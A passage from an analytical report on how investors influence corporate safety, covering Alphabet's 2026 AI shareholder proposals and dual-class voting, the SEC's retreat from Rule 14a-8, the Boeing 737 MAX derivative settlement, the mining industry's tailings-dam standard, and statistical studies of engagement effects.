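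Alphabet urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, saying that it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework" for privacy and security and that another report would be duplicative. Zevin then requested a meeting with management in a letter signed by 42 organisations and 14 individuals who together managed $1.15 trillion. Reuters reported on the letter on 29 April. Lauren Compere of Boston Common, an asset manager that co-filed the proposal, said Alphabet had been given "plenty of chances" to talk and had not taken them. Alphabet did not immediately comment on the letter, so only the investors' account of the refusal is public.

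Most of the signatories' $1.15 trillion was invested outside Alphabet. They owned about $2.2 billion of its shares, or about 0.05% of a company worth roughly $4.4 trillion. A company risks little by turning down a meeting with a group that holds such a small stake.

The group gained a much larger ally when Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said it would vote for the proposal. The investors still did not expect to win. On 5 June the proposal received 6.01% of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The nine other shareholder proposals also failed.

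### How the founders' votes change the result

Alphabet's Class B shares, which insiders hold almost entirely, have ten votes each. They make up 6.9% of all shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes, so they can defeat any proposal even if every other shareholder supports it.

A 2025 proposal requesting data on Alphabet's human rights checks shows how insiders' votes can lower a proposal's overall support. It won 4.5% of all votes but an estimated 11.9% of independent votes. These figures are consistent if insiders cast about 62.2% of all votes, all of them against. Other shareholders then cast the remaining 37.8%, and the 4.5% in favour is 11.9% of that share.

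*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* makes a similar estimate for 2026 by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so outsiders can't check that assumption. If some Class B holders abstained or supported a proposal, its support among the other shareholders was lower than the estimate in the last column of the table.

| Proposal at Alphabet, 2026 | Support as counted | Estimated support without Class B |
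|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on climate goals and data centres' power use | 7.33% | 22.6% |
| Report on customer data and government misuse | 6.01% | 18.5% |
| Add AI oversight to the audit committee's duties | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI's water use | 1.50% | 4.6% |

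On the same assumption, shareholders outside Class B cast only 32.4% of the votes at the meeting. No proposal could get more than that if all Class B shareholders opposed it, and the proposal for equal voting came close.

But none of the AI proposals would have reached 50% even without the Class B shares that give Alphabet's founders control, and the one on government misuse would still have lost by about four to one. Most ordinary voting shareholders either agreed with the board or did not think these reports were worth requesting.

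The founders' votes make it harder for a losing proposal to return, because the thresholds for resubmission include them. At the 2026 turnout, a proposal needed about 15% of the votes outside Class B to qualify again after a first attempt, 46% after a second and 77% after a third. The proposal on data used for AI got 12.31% of all votes in 2025 and 12.21% in 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that it will qualify for 2027, but applies the threshold of 15% of all votes after three attempts, when the rule applies it after two. Alphabet could therefore exclude the best-supported AI proposal on its ballot, even though more than a third of the votes outside Class B may have favoured it.

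### Meta and Amazon

Meta has a similar two-class structure, and its shareholders also rejected all ten outside proposals in 2026. An automated MarketBeat report of the preliminary results put support at about 10% for a proposal for a report on AI data use and about 26% for one vote per share. Proposals on human rights, child safety and data protection got no more than about 7%. A proposal for Meta to publish its voting results by share class got about 20%. Publishing them would replace estimates like those for Alphabet with actual counts.

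AI proposals lose heavily even at Amazon, where the founder, Jeff Bezos, holds only a little over 9% of the shares and has no veto. In 2025 a proposal to assess the human rights risks of Amazon's AI won more than 10% of the vote, according to *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026). The most popular proposal that year, on working conditions in warehouses, won just over 22%.

Four asset managers, BlackRock, Fidelity, State Street and Vanguard, together own more than 21% of Amazon, so a shareholder proposal there has little chance of winning a majority without their votes. Exame (2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have retreated from pressing companies on climate. There is little reason to expect them to be bolder about AI. Investors have also pressed Microsoft and Apple on data privacy and the oversight of AI.

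### What the proposals leave out

Alphabet's ten proposals dealt with harms that are already visible and can be serious, such as surveillance, misinformation, misuse of personal data, and the electricity and water that data centres consume. None covered AI systems that escape human control or help someone make a weapon capable of killing millions, the dangers that led Jaan Tallinn to invest in AI laboratories. Alphabet could have published every requested report without slowing the training of its next model or changing its safeguards.

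The proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's written duties came closest to addressing catastrophic risks, since a committee responsible for AI could examine those too. Canada's SHARE filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, and Alphabet replied that it had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says this was the only proposal that could be said to have influenced the company. But the analysis gives no date for the request, so Alphabet may have created the committee before receiving it. The committee also met only once in 2025, and creating it required very little of Alphabet.

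SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that leading laboratories admit their work poses "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". Yet in the proposals it has filed for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the group asks each company to report how much money AI earns and how much it must earn to justify the investment. Such a report could slow a company down by revealing that its data centres are a poor investment, or push managers to release products sooner to improve the figures. In October 2026 the group also asked three banks to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

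A pension fund that owns shares in almost every large company has a financial reason to ask about catastrophe, because a disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt its whole portfolio. It would still have to persuade shareholders who own mainly Alphabet, and who may gain if Alphabet takes a risk that falls mostly on others. Its request would also have to be specific enough to change how engineers work without giving the company grounds to call it micromanagement.

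### The SEC stops judging disputes

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter confirming that they accepted its reasons. The requests were voluntary, but companies and investors generally treated the staff's answer as final. In February 2025, the staff made it easier to exclude proposals as micromanagement. On 17 November 2025, they announced that they would stop answering nearly all no-action requests for the 2026 season, citing a backlog after the government shutdown.

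A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal could still get a letter from SEC staff saying that they would "not object", as Keel, May and Pustulka explain in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. The company only had to state that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff did not check this claim. On 14 August 2026, the staff stopped sending even these letters. A company must still file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 days before it publishes its final proxy statement.

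Amazon used the new procedure to exclude at least seven proposals from its 2026 ballot. One, from the American Baptist Home Mission Society, concerned responsible AI. Amazon excluded it because it had won too few votes in the past, and Grogan-Fenn thinks the SEC might well have agreed under the old system. The exclusion of a proposal on Amazon's lobbying was more contentious. Amazon called the proposal micromanagement, though similar ones had won at least 23.5% of the vote every year from 2020 to 2024.

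Companies in general did not rush to exclude proposals. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) cites a Reuters count showing that 66% of known proposals had reached the ballot by mid-June, up from 59% a year earlier. The number of proposals filed changed more. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts 627 in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than in 2025. Social proposals fell from 209 to 141 and environmental ones from 110 to 75, while corporate governance proposals rose by about a fifth. The law firm suggests that proponents moved to subjects that were harder for companies to exclude, although social and environmental proposals had already been declining for several years.

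Shareholders also filed six lawsuits over excluded proposals, after hardly any in about 50 years. New York pension funds sued the telecoms company AT&T, which soon agreed to include their proposal on workforce diversity. According to IR Impact, five of the six cases ended well for the shareholders. A&O Shearman counts three settlements, one shareholder win and two cases that essentially went the companies' way, so the two accounts disagree about at least one case. Suing is much harder to afford for a church charity or an individual with a few thousand dollars of shares than for a pension fund.

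### The proposed repeal

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules. It argues mainly that Congress never gave it the authority to make the rule. It says the rule's age does not justify keeping it, because "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority" (quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*). A&O Shearman calls this reasoning startling, because if the rule is unlawful now, it has presumably been unlawful for much of its 84 years.

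Zevin would have to prepare its own voting materials and distribute them to Alphabet's shareholders, unless state law or Alphabet's own rules said otherwise. The SEC also wants to let management vote as it likes on a proposal that the company's voting card leaves out, using the votes of any shareholder who returns the card without ticking a box to forbid this.

Public comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC had not taken a final vote by 1 December. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), BCLP expects the SEC to approve the proposal because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners, and thinks that opponents may sue. A&O Shearman thinks a final rule is unlikely to affect the 2027 season. But James McRitchie, an investor who campaigns for Rule 14a-8 and filed the lobbying proposal that Amazon excluded, warns in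 *Lobby Day* (2026) that the SEC could vote before that season. Rule 14a-8 remains in force for now, but only the courts and its shareholders can hold a company to account for excluding a proposal.

### Is it worth filing a proposal that will lose?

The SEC estimates that repealing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, Alphabet's ten proposals cost the company about $490,000, roughly what it earned in two minutes of 2025. The cost matters more to small companies, but it is a poor reason to exempt the largest AI developers from the rule. McRitchie objects that the SEC did not put a dollar value on any of the rule's benefits.

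The complaint about politics is more serious. The SEC argues that proponents often use the ballot to promote interests that other shareholders don't share, and cites how few proposals win a majority. One of Alphabet's ten proposals fits this description well. In *Shareholders Warn Alphabet That Its 'Viewpoint Bubble' Will Eventually Burst* (2026), the conservative National Center for Public Policy Research called for a committee to study the risks of political uniformity among the company's leaders. The center also planned to use the meeting to attack climate science. Its proposal received 0.16% of the vote.

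But a low vote does not always mean shareholders are uninterested. Nearly all votes outside Class B seem to have supported equal voting, but the founders' votes defeated it. Shareholders also do not simply vote for the political side they prefer. The best-supported AI proposal at Alphabet came from another conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center.

Proponents say that winning the vote is not the main purpose of shareholder proposals. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a non-profit that led climate proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, said the proposals gave investors a chance to signal concern, according to Exame. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors describes proposals as a cheap "pulse check" for directors. But the signal can mislead. A board that sees 6% support for a report on government misuse may reasonably conclude that most of its shareholders are content.

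Persistence has worked when shareholders sought more rights. McRitchie's best example is *proxy access*, the right of shareholders to put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot, which spread from six companies to about 800. But large investors wanted that right for themselves, and they have been much less enthusiastic about reports on AI.

A proposal also creates a dated record that directors knew about a risk, which could matter in a later lawsuit. The proposal on government misuse warned that Alphabet could face European privacy fines of up to 4% of its revenue, or about $16 billion on its 2025 sales. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give a warning from a proposal that 94% of the vote did not support, and Alphabet could cite the result in its defence.

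If the SEC repeals the rule, dissatisfied shareholders can still vote against directors. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, the board's chair, John Hennessy, won re-election with 85% of the vote, or an estimated 54% excluding the Class B shares. He has been a director since 2004, and the longest-serving directors generally drew the most opposition, so the result can't be read as a protest about AI. Investors who wanted their votes to be read that way would have to announce their reason before voting.

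## Boeing and mine-waste dams: investors and safety in two hazardous industries

Shareholders who can't win a vote at the annual meeting can sue the directors, as American pension funds did after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. They can also make the same request of a whole industry, as the Church of England Pensions Board and Sweden's public pension funds did after a mine-waste dam collapsed in Brazil. Both groups acted after hundreds of people had died, and both got companies to agree in writing to changes. The mining investors got more, although it is still unclear how much safer the dams are.

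### The suit against Boeing's directors

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. The model was out of service for 20 months. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, trustee of the state's pension fund, and a pension fund for police and firefighters led a lawsuit against Boeing's directors, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*.

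This was a *derivative suit*, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether a company sues anyone, so the funds first had to show that asking these directors to sue themselves would be futile. They used internal documents obtained through shareholders' right under Delaware law to inspect company records. An early backer of an AI laboratory may have waived that right.

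The funds accused the directors of breaching their duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark doctrine after an earlier Delaware case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) describe in *Boeing* a recent series of cases in which the Delaware court found that directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster.

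On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the Boeing case go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board set up no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first and the second (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). On the facts alleged, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and directors heard about it mainly when managers chose to bring it up. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

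At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The parties settled before a trial, so no court decided whether the directors had failed in their duty.

### What the settlement required

In November 2021 the two sides agreed to settle for $237.5 million, one of the largest derivative settlements on record, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement*. The directors paid none of it. Their insurers paid Boeing, less lawyers' fees and expenses, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*. Future directors who neglect safety therefore have little reason to fear having to pay such a settlement themselves, although the publicity and the legal process were presumably unpleasant.

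The other terms concerned how Boeing is run. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by one of the funds' law firms, lists these:

- Boeing would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product-safety oversight, and at least three directors would have such a background.
- Its bylaws would require different people to serve as chief executive and as chair of the board.
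- It would run an ombudsperson programme for five years, through which employees could raise safety concerns.

DiNapoli called these needed safety reforms when a judge approved the settlement in early 2022, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The shareholders' demands are on record and Boeing agreed to them, so the suit passes the first of the three tests for investor influence. It does less well on the second test, because none of the terms required Boeing to build aircraft more slowly or spend much more on checking them. Boeing had already separated the jobs of chair and chief executive in 2019, so the settlement term on this mainly made an existing arrangement harder to reverse.

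Of the settlement's terms, the appointment of an ombudsperson is the closest to daily work. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some Boeing engineers approve aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays these engineers, and a manager who is behind schedule may put pressure on them. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* describes the ombudsperson as a "neutral third party" for employees who fear retaliation. But the ombudsperson reports to an executive, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, which is odd because the board had allegedly relied on executives to tell it about safety.

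### The door plug and the regulator's findings

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair in September 2023, and that four bolts that should have held it in place were missing afterwards. Nobody had recorded the work properly. In June 2025, the board blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA's supervision.

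The settlement had been in force for about a year and a half when the bolts went missing. The funds had sued over a flaw in the aircraft's design and the board's failure to ask about it, but the next serious accident came from careless assembly. Although it would be unfair to expect a new director to spot a loose panel, the accident shows how little the settlement's terms had to do with work on the factory floor.

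In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA appointed under a 2020 law published its review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel had started work before the door-plug accident and did not investigate it. It found a disconnect between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced, and it doubted that staff trusted the company's reporting channels. Boeing had reorganised the unit of engineers who act for the FAA, which made it harder for managers to interfere with them. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate against these engineers, for example through pay decisions, even though protecting them was one of the ombudsperson's main purposes.

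In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these engineers to sign off an aircraft that did not meet standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time. A month later the FAA raised the limit on 737 MAX production that it had imposed after the accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 42. It evidently thought that production had improved enough. Unlike the shareholders' settlement, the limit had forced Boeing to give up output for safety.

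### Had shareholders weakened safety themselves?

Many of Boeing's critics think its shareholders were part of the problem. Boeing spent more than $40 billion buying back shares between 2013 and early 2019, and the critics argue that it should have spent more of this money on engineering. Buybacks return cash to shareholders and tend to raise the share price, so the pension funds that later sued were among those who stood to gain.

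There is good evidence that commercial pressure affected the design of the MAX. A 2020 report by the transport committee of the House of Representatives described strong pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, hold down costs and avoid requiring pilots to train in simulators. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary, so managers had a direct financial reason to resist any change that would lead regulators to require it.

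It is much harder to show that this pressure came from shareholders. Airbus was winning orders away from Boeing, and a privately owned Boeing would have wanted them back too. The money Boeing spent on buybacks could have paid for more engineering, but that doesn't show Boeing would otherwise have spent it on safety. Boeing also stopped its buybacks in 2019 and its dividend in 2020, years before its workers left out the bolts. By then it had large debts and many undelivered aircraft, so its need for cash may have pushed the factory to hurry even without shareholders demanding payouts. Statistical studies have linked financial pressure to workplace injuries at other companies, which makes the critics' argument about Boeing plausible but doesn't prove it.

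### One request to a whole industry

Mines produce *tailings*, the crushed rock and water left over from extracting metal. Companies usually store them behind dams, which have to stay stable long after the mine closes. On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people, or 272 by the count investors now use.

Soon afterwards the Pensions Board and the Swedish funds' ethics council called for an industry-wide response. They met with engineers, regulators, mining companies and people from the affected communities, and learned that nobody knew how many tailings dams existed or where they all were. No standard existed for reporting on them either.

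The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Church of England Pensions Board & Swedish Council on Ethics* reports that the two bodies wrote to 683 listed companies in April 2019, with the support of 96 investors who managed $10.3 trillion. They asked each company to publish on its website, within 45 days, details of every tailings facility it controlled. The letter contained 20 fairly basic questions about engineering and management. A company could answer them without closing a mine, but refusing would have been awkward so soon after Brumadinho.

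The investors later extended the list to 726 companies. By that autumn, 310 (43%) had replied, according to the Church of England. The 43% figure understates the response, because 179 of the companies that replied had no tailings dams and the largest companies were more likely to reply. The replies covered 69% of the mining industry by market value. The investors then assigned someone to follow up with each company that had not replied. They eventually had answers from 45 of the 50 largest mining companies and 87% of the industry by value, according to the Church of England's history of the initiative.

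The replies described 1,743 facilities holding 44.54 billion cubic metres of waste, according to Global Tailings Review's *Lessons from Tailings Facility Data Disclosures* (2020). About 10% of the facilities had experienced a stability problem at some time. Mining Weekly's *Upstream tailings dams pose much higher stability risks, study finds* reported a figure of 18.3% for active "upstream" dams, which builders raise in stages on top of the settled waste. Brumadinho was an upstream dam. The companies supplied these figures themselves, and the problems ranged from minor to serious, so a company that kept good records could look worse than one that kept none.

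In January 2020 the investors and their partners put the data into a free public database. Elaine Baker, the academic who led the analysis, said that people outside the industry had never had access to this range of information on so many of the largest dams. The companies' responses are some of the strongest evidence of investor influence in any industry discussed here, because the request had a date and a list of questions, hundreds of companies answered it, and few of them had published anything comparable before.

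### From a database to a standard

The investors had also called for a global standard, and worked on it with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), a trade association of large mining companies. Bruno Oberle, a former Swiss environment minister, led the process as independent chair with a panel of experts. The Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management appeared in August 2020. ICMM's members promised that dams whose failure would have "extreme" or "very high" consequences would meet it by August 2023, and the rest by August 2025.

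Other companies had made no such promise. In December 2020 the investors asked more than 300 of them to commit to the standard. As of January 2022, 183 still had not done so, and the Pensions Board said it would vote against the chairs of such companies, according to the Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings*.

| Date | What the investors wanted | Response |
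|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | Details of every dam | 310 of 726 companies replied, or 69% of the industry by market value |
| By 2024 | The same | 87% by market value |
| January 2024 | A commitment to the standard | 77 of 244 companies, or 52% by market value |
| August 2025 | Full conformity with the standard at ICMM members' dams | 67% of 836 facilities |

Support fell as the request became harder to meet. The Church of England (2024) announced that the standard was "the norm for the market", but 126 companies, with 35% of the industry's value, had given no formal response or were using another standard. Investors achieved most when the trade association, ICMM, brought its members in together. Of the 77 companies that had committed, 24 were ICMM members that had done so at the launch. The other 53 made up less than 14% of the industry by value, which is a rough upper limit on what investors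 had gained by approaching companies one at a time.

ICMM's members missed the final deadline at about 276 facilities, which only partly conformed to the standard in August 2025. Dodgson reports in *ICMM publishes report on members’ collective progress towards full conformance with GISTM* that more than 80% of the most dangerous dams conformed fully. All of those dams should have done so two years earlier. Between 53% and 65% of the other dams conformed fully, depending on how dangerous they were. Still, the standard seems to have changed how companies work. Cartwright writes that it established board oversight, independent reviews and stronger technical roles. ICMM said that meeting the standard had required significant time and resources.

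### What independent checks show

So far there is very little independent evidence. ICMM calculated the 67% from the companies' own disclosures. UNEP, ICMM and the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment founded the Global Tailings Management Institute to organise outside audits and certify dams. They launched it in Johannesburg in January 2025, almost six years after the disaster (UNEP, *New independent institute to drive and assess the implementation*, 2025).

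The institute appointed its first chief executive, Ed Toms, in early 2026 but still had to appoint auditors, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*. It began work on its audit rules in April. On 2 November it cancelled a workshop where it was due to report on progress and hear from outsiders. In an open letter published four days later in Earthworks' *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence* (2026), fourteen civil society groups complained that the institute had given no reason for the cancellation. They also asked it to prove that it was independent of the mining industry, a fair request because the industry's trade association helped found the institute.

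Dams have continued to fail. In 2022 one collapsed at Jagersfontein in South Africa, killing two people, and several more failed in 2025, including a significant failure in Zambia in February. Modern Mining (2026) concluded that companies were implementing the standard too slowly for the risk. Many dams fall outside the standard, so these failures don't prove that it is useless. Jagersfontein was a "legacy" site left over from earlier mining. By January 2024 a new public register listed more than 14,000 facilities in 77 countries, so the 836 that ICMM's members reported on were at most 6% of the total. Shareholders of listed companies have no obvious way to influence a dam that is owned by a government or has no owner.

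### Why the mining investors got further

The mining investors appear to have achieved more than the Boeing shareholders, though the evidence is limited. They obtained previously unpublished information and a standard that hundreds of dams now meet, according to their owners. The Boeing suit won money and a few changes at one company, where investigators later found serious safety failings. Nobody has shown that either effort reduced the number of accidents.

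The difference is partly one of method. A lawsuit over directors' duties concerns what the directors have already failed to do, and its outcome depends on what both sides will accept to avoid a trial. The mining investors could choose their own questions and start with an easy one. Once a company had published a list of its dams, it could less easily object when investors asked how it managed them.

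Tailings dams were also unusually easy for investors to track. A dam stays in one place, its height and type of construction are known, and satellites can monitor it. Investors with no engineering training can count how many dams a company has listed and how many meet the standard. At Boeing, they had no way to count missing bolts behind the panels of finished aircraft, and it would have been even harder to measure whether engineers felt free to refuse to sign off.

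The timing also helped, because Brumadinho had just shown every mining company how serious a dam failure could be, and the investors did not have to argue that the danger was real. But this makes it harder to judge how much credit they deserve for the standard. The largest mining companies had their own reasons to act and might have written a standard without them, though probably a weaker one. The investors deserve much clearer credit for the disclosures, which companies made in response to their letter. A disaster alone can't explain why the mining effort went further than the one at Boeing, since the 737 MAX crashes also came before the shareholders' demands.

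AI investors have had few of these advantages. The easiest hazards to measure in Alphabet's 2026 shareholder proposals were its data centres' electricity and water use, and investors have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape human control. They have also rarely made one request to the whole industry. Zevin's letter went to Alphabet alone, and its proposal competed with nine others on the ballot. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter was addressed to every laboratory, but its opening request was a six-month pause, whereas the mining investors had begun with 20 questions.

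Anthropic's pledge to pause was its own rule, not part of a shared standard, so the company could remove it in February 2026 without consulting its competitors or a United Nations agency. Many mining companies missed their deadlines under the shared standard for their industry, but none of them can rewrite that standard alone to bring itself into compliance.

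## What statistical studies of owner influence have found

The Church of England Pensions Board and the Swedish funds know how many mining companies answered their letter, but not how many would have published the same details without it. Economists try to answer this kind of question by comparing many companies, but the comparison can mislead if investors pick companies that were going to improve anyway. The most convincing studies rely on a chance event, such as a lottery, that changes an investor's influence without changing which companies the investor chose.

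### Investors who can fly direct

Venture capitalists claim to help their companies as well as choose good ones. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, used new airline routes to test this. One of their examples is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City whose investor was in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The quickest trip between them went through Chicago until 1988, when Delta Airlines introduced a direct flight that made visiting Anesta much easier.

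The investor had chosen Anesta before the route opened, so the new flight could not have affected that choice. If Anesta's patenting then rose more than that of companies whose investors had gained no quicker route, more frequent visits would be a likely reason. A boom in Salt Lake City or Boston could also have raised patenting, so the economists allowed for changes in both cities. The results also held for routes that airlines opened because of mergers or new hubs, events that no start-up could have brought about.

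The data covered 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. New airline routes shortened the round trip between investor and company by an average of 126 minutes for 1,131 pairs. Those companies' patents rose by 3.1%, and citations per patent, a rough measure of quality, rose by 5.8%. Their chance of listing on the stock market in a given year rose by about one percentage point. Most of these increases took one to two years to appear.

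The effect came from quicker routes to the lead investor, which the economists defined as the one that had backed the company longest. Quicker routes to other investors made no measurable difference. The effect on patents was also much larger in young companies. These findings suggest that a safety-motivated investor should invest early and take responsibility for the relationship with the company, which Jaan Tallinn did more fully at Anthropic than at DeepMind.

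The main weakness is that Bernstein and colleagues could not observe the visits. They surveyed venture capitalists instead, and 86% of the 306 who replied agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies in person. But only 14.5% of those they approached replied, and all were alumni of the economists' own universities.

The study also measured innovation rather than safety. Founders and investors both want patents and a successful listing, so the results don't show what happens when an investor visits to argue for something the founder dislikes. If regular visits help a company invent more and list sooner, an investor who regularly visits an AI laboratory to make it more careful could also speed it up.

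### Private requests to listed companies

*Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large investor's private requests to American companies. The investor's records from 1999 to 2009 contain 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 listed firms. The investor used letters, emails, phone calls, meetings with managers and its votes, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2015).

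Companies made the requested change in 18% of the sequences. They agreed to 24% of requests about corporate governance but only 13% of those about environmental and social matters. A successful request took nearly a year and a half on average. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and could afford the change. They were also more likely to agree when investors worked together.

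The target companies' shares beat those of similar-sized firms by 7.1% in the year after a successful request began, and did not react to unsuccessful ones. The changes may have made the companies more valuable, or well-managed companies may be both more willing to listen and more likely to do well.

The same three economists later studied campaigns in which many investors approach a company together (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2021, *Coordinated Engagements*, revised April 2026). They used data from Principles for Responsible Investment, the investor network that helped to found the tailings institute. The 31 campaigns began between 2007 and 2015 and involved 224 investment organisations. Of the 1,077 approaches with a recorded result, 52.7% succeeded.

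Fifteen of the campaigns had lead investors, who did most of the work with support from the others. Having a leader raised the success rate by 23% to 31% after the economists allowed for differences between target companies and between groups of investors. Without a leader, each investor can leave the effort to the others. Leaders were more successful if they came from the target company's country, presumably because they knew more about it. The network decided which campaigns would have leaders, so the investors could not reserve leaders for the easiest targets. But the network did not choose at random, so some unmeasured difference between the campaigns could still explain part of the result.

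The two success rates, 18% and 52.7%, cover different requests, and different people decided what counted as success, so the gap does not show that investors had become three times as persuasive. Neither rate accounts for companies that would have made the change without being asked. An investor who talks regularly to managers may learn what they already plan to do and then ask for it, which makes the investor's record look better. A researcher who reads the files afterwards may not be able to tell that the change was already planned.

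### A letter sent at random

Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, dealt with this problem by randomly choosing which companies would get a request. They worked with an index provider, a firm that compiles lists of shares that many investment funds copy. The provider's climate indices were going to drop companies without a "science-based" climate target, a plan to cut emissions that an independent organisation checks against the Paris climate agreement.

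The provider's indices included 1,227 companies that had neither such a target nor a promise to set one, but it could write to only 300. The researchers chose the 300 by lottery within each country. The provider's chief executive then wrote to the head of each chosen company's board, explained the rule, and asked the company to commit to a target by the end of 2022.

| After one year | Received the letter | Did not receive it |
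|---|---|---|
| Companies | 300 | 927 |
| Had committed to a target or set one | 63 (21.0%) | 146 (15.7%) |
| Had a target that the outside body had approved | 12 (4.0%) | 42 (4.5%) |

A lottery makes the two groups alike on average, even in things nobody has measured, such as what managers were already planning. The companies that got no letter therefore give a good estimate of what the recipients would have done without one. At their rate of 15.7%, about 47 of the 300 recipients would have committed anyway, so the letter probably persuaded about 16.

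Without the second group, the index provider could have claimed all 63 companies as successes and overstated its influence about fourfold. Nobody knows whether the success rates in the studies of private requests need a similar correction, but this example is a good reason not to take them at face value.

The letter raised the chance of a commitment by about a third, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 6% to 64%. Making a commitment also required little at first, because companies had up to two years to submit a target. After one year, companies that received the letter were no more likely than the others to have an approved target.

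The longer-term results are more encouraging. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024; online summary since updated) reports that the letter raised the share of companies with a commitment or target by 6.4 percentage points within two years and cut companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years, with no detectable effect on their value. The estimated cut in emissions is surprisingly large. If it is an average for all recipients, the additional companies that made commitments could hardly account for it alone, so either the letter also affected companies it did not prompt to make a commitment, or the estimate is too high.

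All 1,227 companies were subject to the same published rule, whether or not they got a letter, so the experiment measured the effect of telling a company's board about a threat that already existed. The money directly behind the threat was modest. Funds that tracked this provider's climate indices held an estimated $100 million, though much larger institutions also used the indices.

Heeb and Kölbel warn against applying the result too broadly. The request was specific and cheap to meet, came from a chief executive, and carried a clear penalty. They don't know whether a letter asking for expensive reforms would work. They also left out 63 companies on a list of the world's largest emitters, because a much bigger group of investors was already pressing those companies.

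### Owners and physical harm

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, so they can replace the managers without having to persuade anyone. Studies of companies after these purchases come closer to measuring safety, but reach opposite results in different industries.

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) examined buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. They found official injury records for 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 of these companies and compared them with similar workplaces in the same industries. Before the buyouts, these workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees, judging by the figures in the paper. Over the next four years, the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11.1% to 15.0%.

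Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations after buyouts, which makes it less likely that new owners were simply discouraging workers from reporting injuries. In interviews, executives said their companies had concentrated on their main business and monitored it more closely, and some had set out to reduce injuries.

Changes in the boardroom don't seem to explain the improvement. The improvement was unrelated to whether the new owner replaced the board's chair or put its own executives on the board, and it was smaller where the chief executive left. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on leadership changes, which were mostly what investors asked for at Uber and Boeing. The study's main weakness is that private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and may prefer those whose operations are easy to improve.

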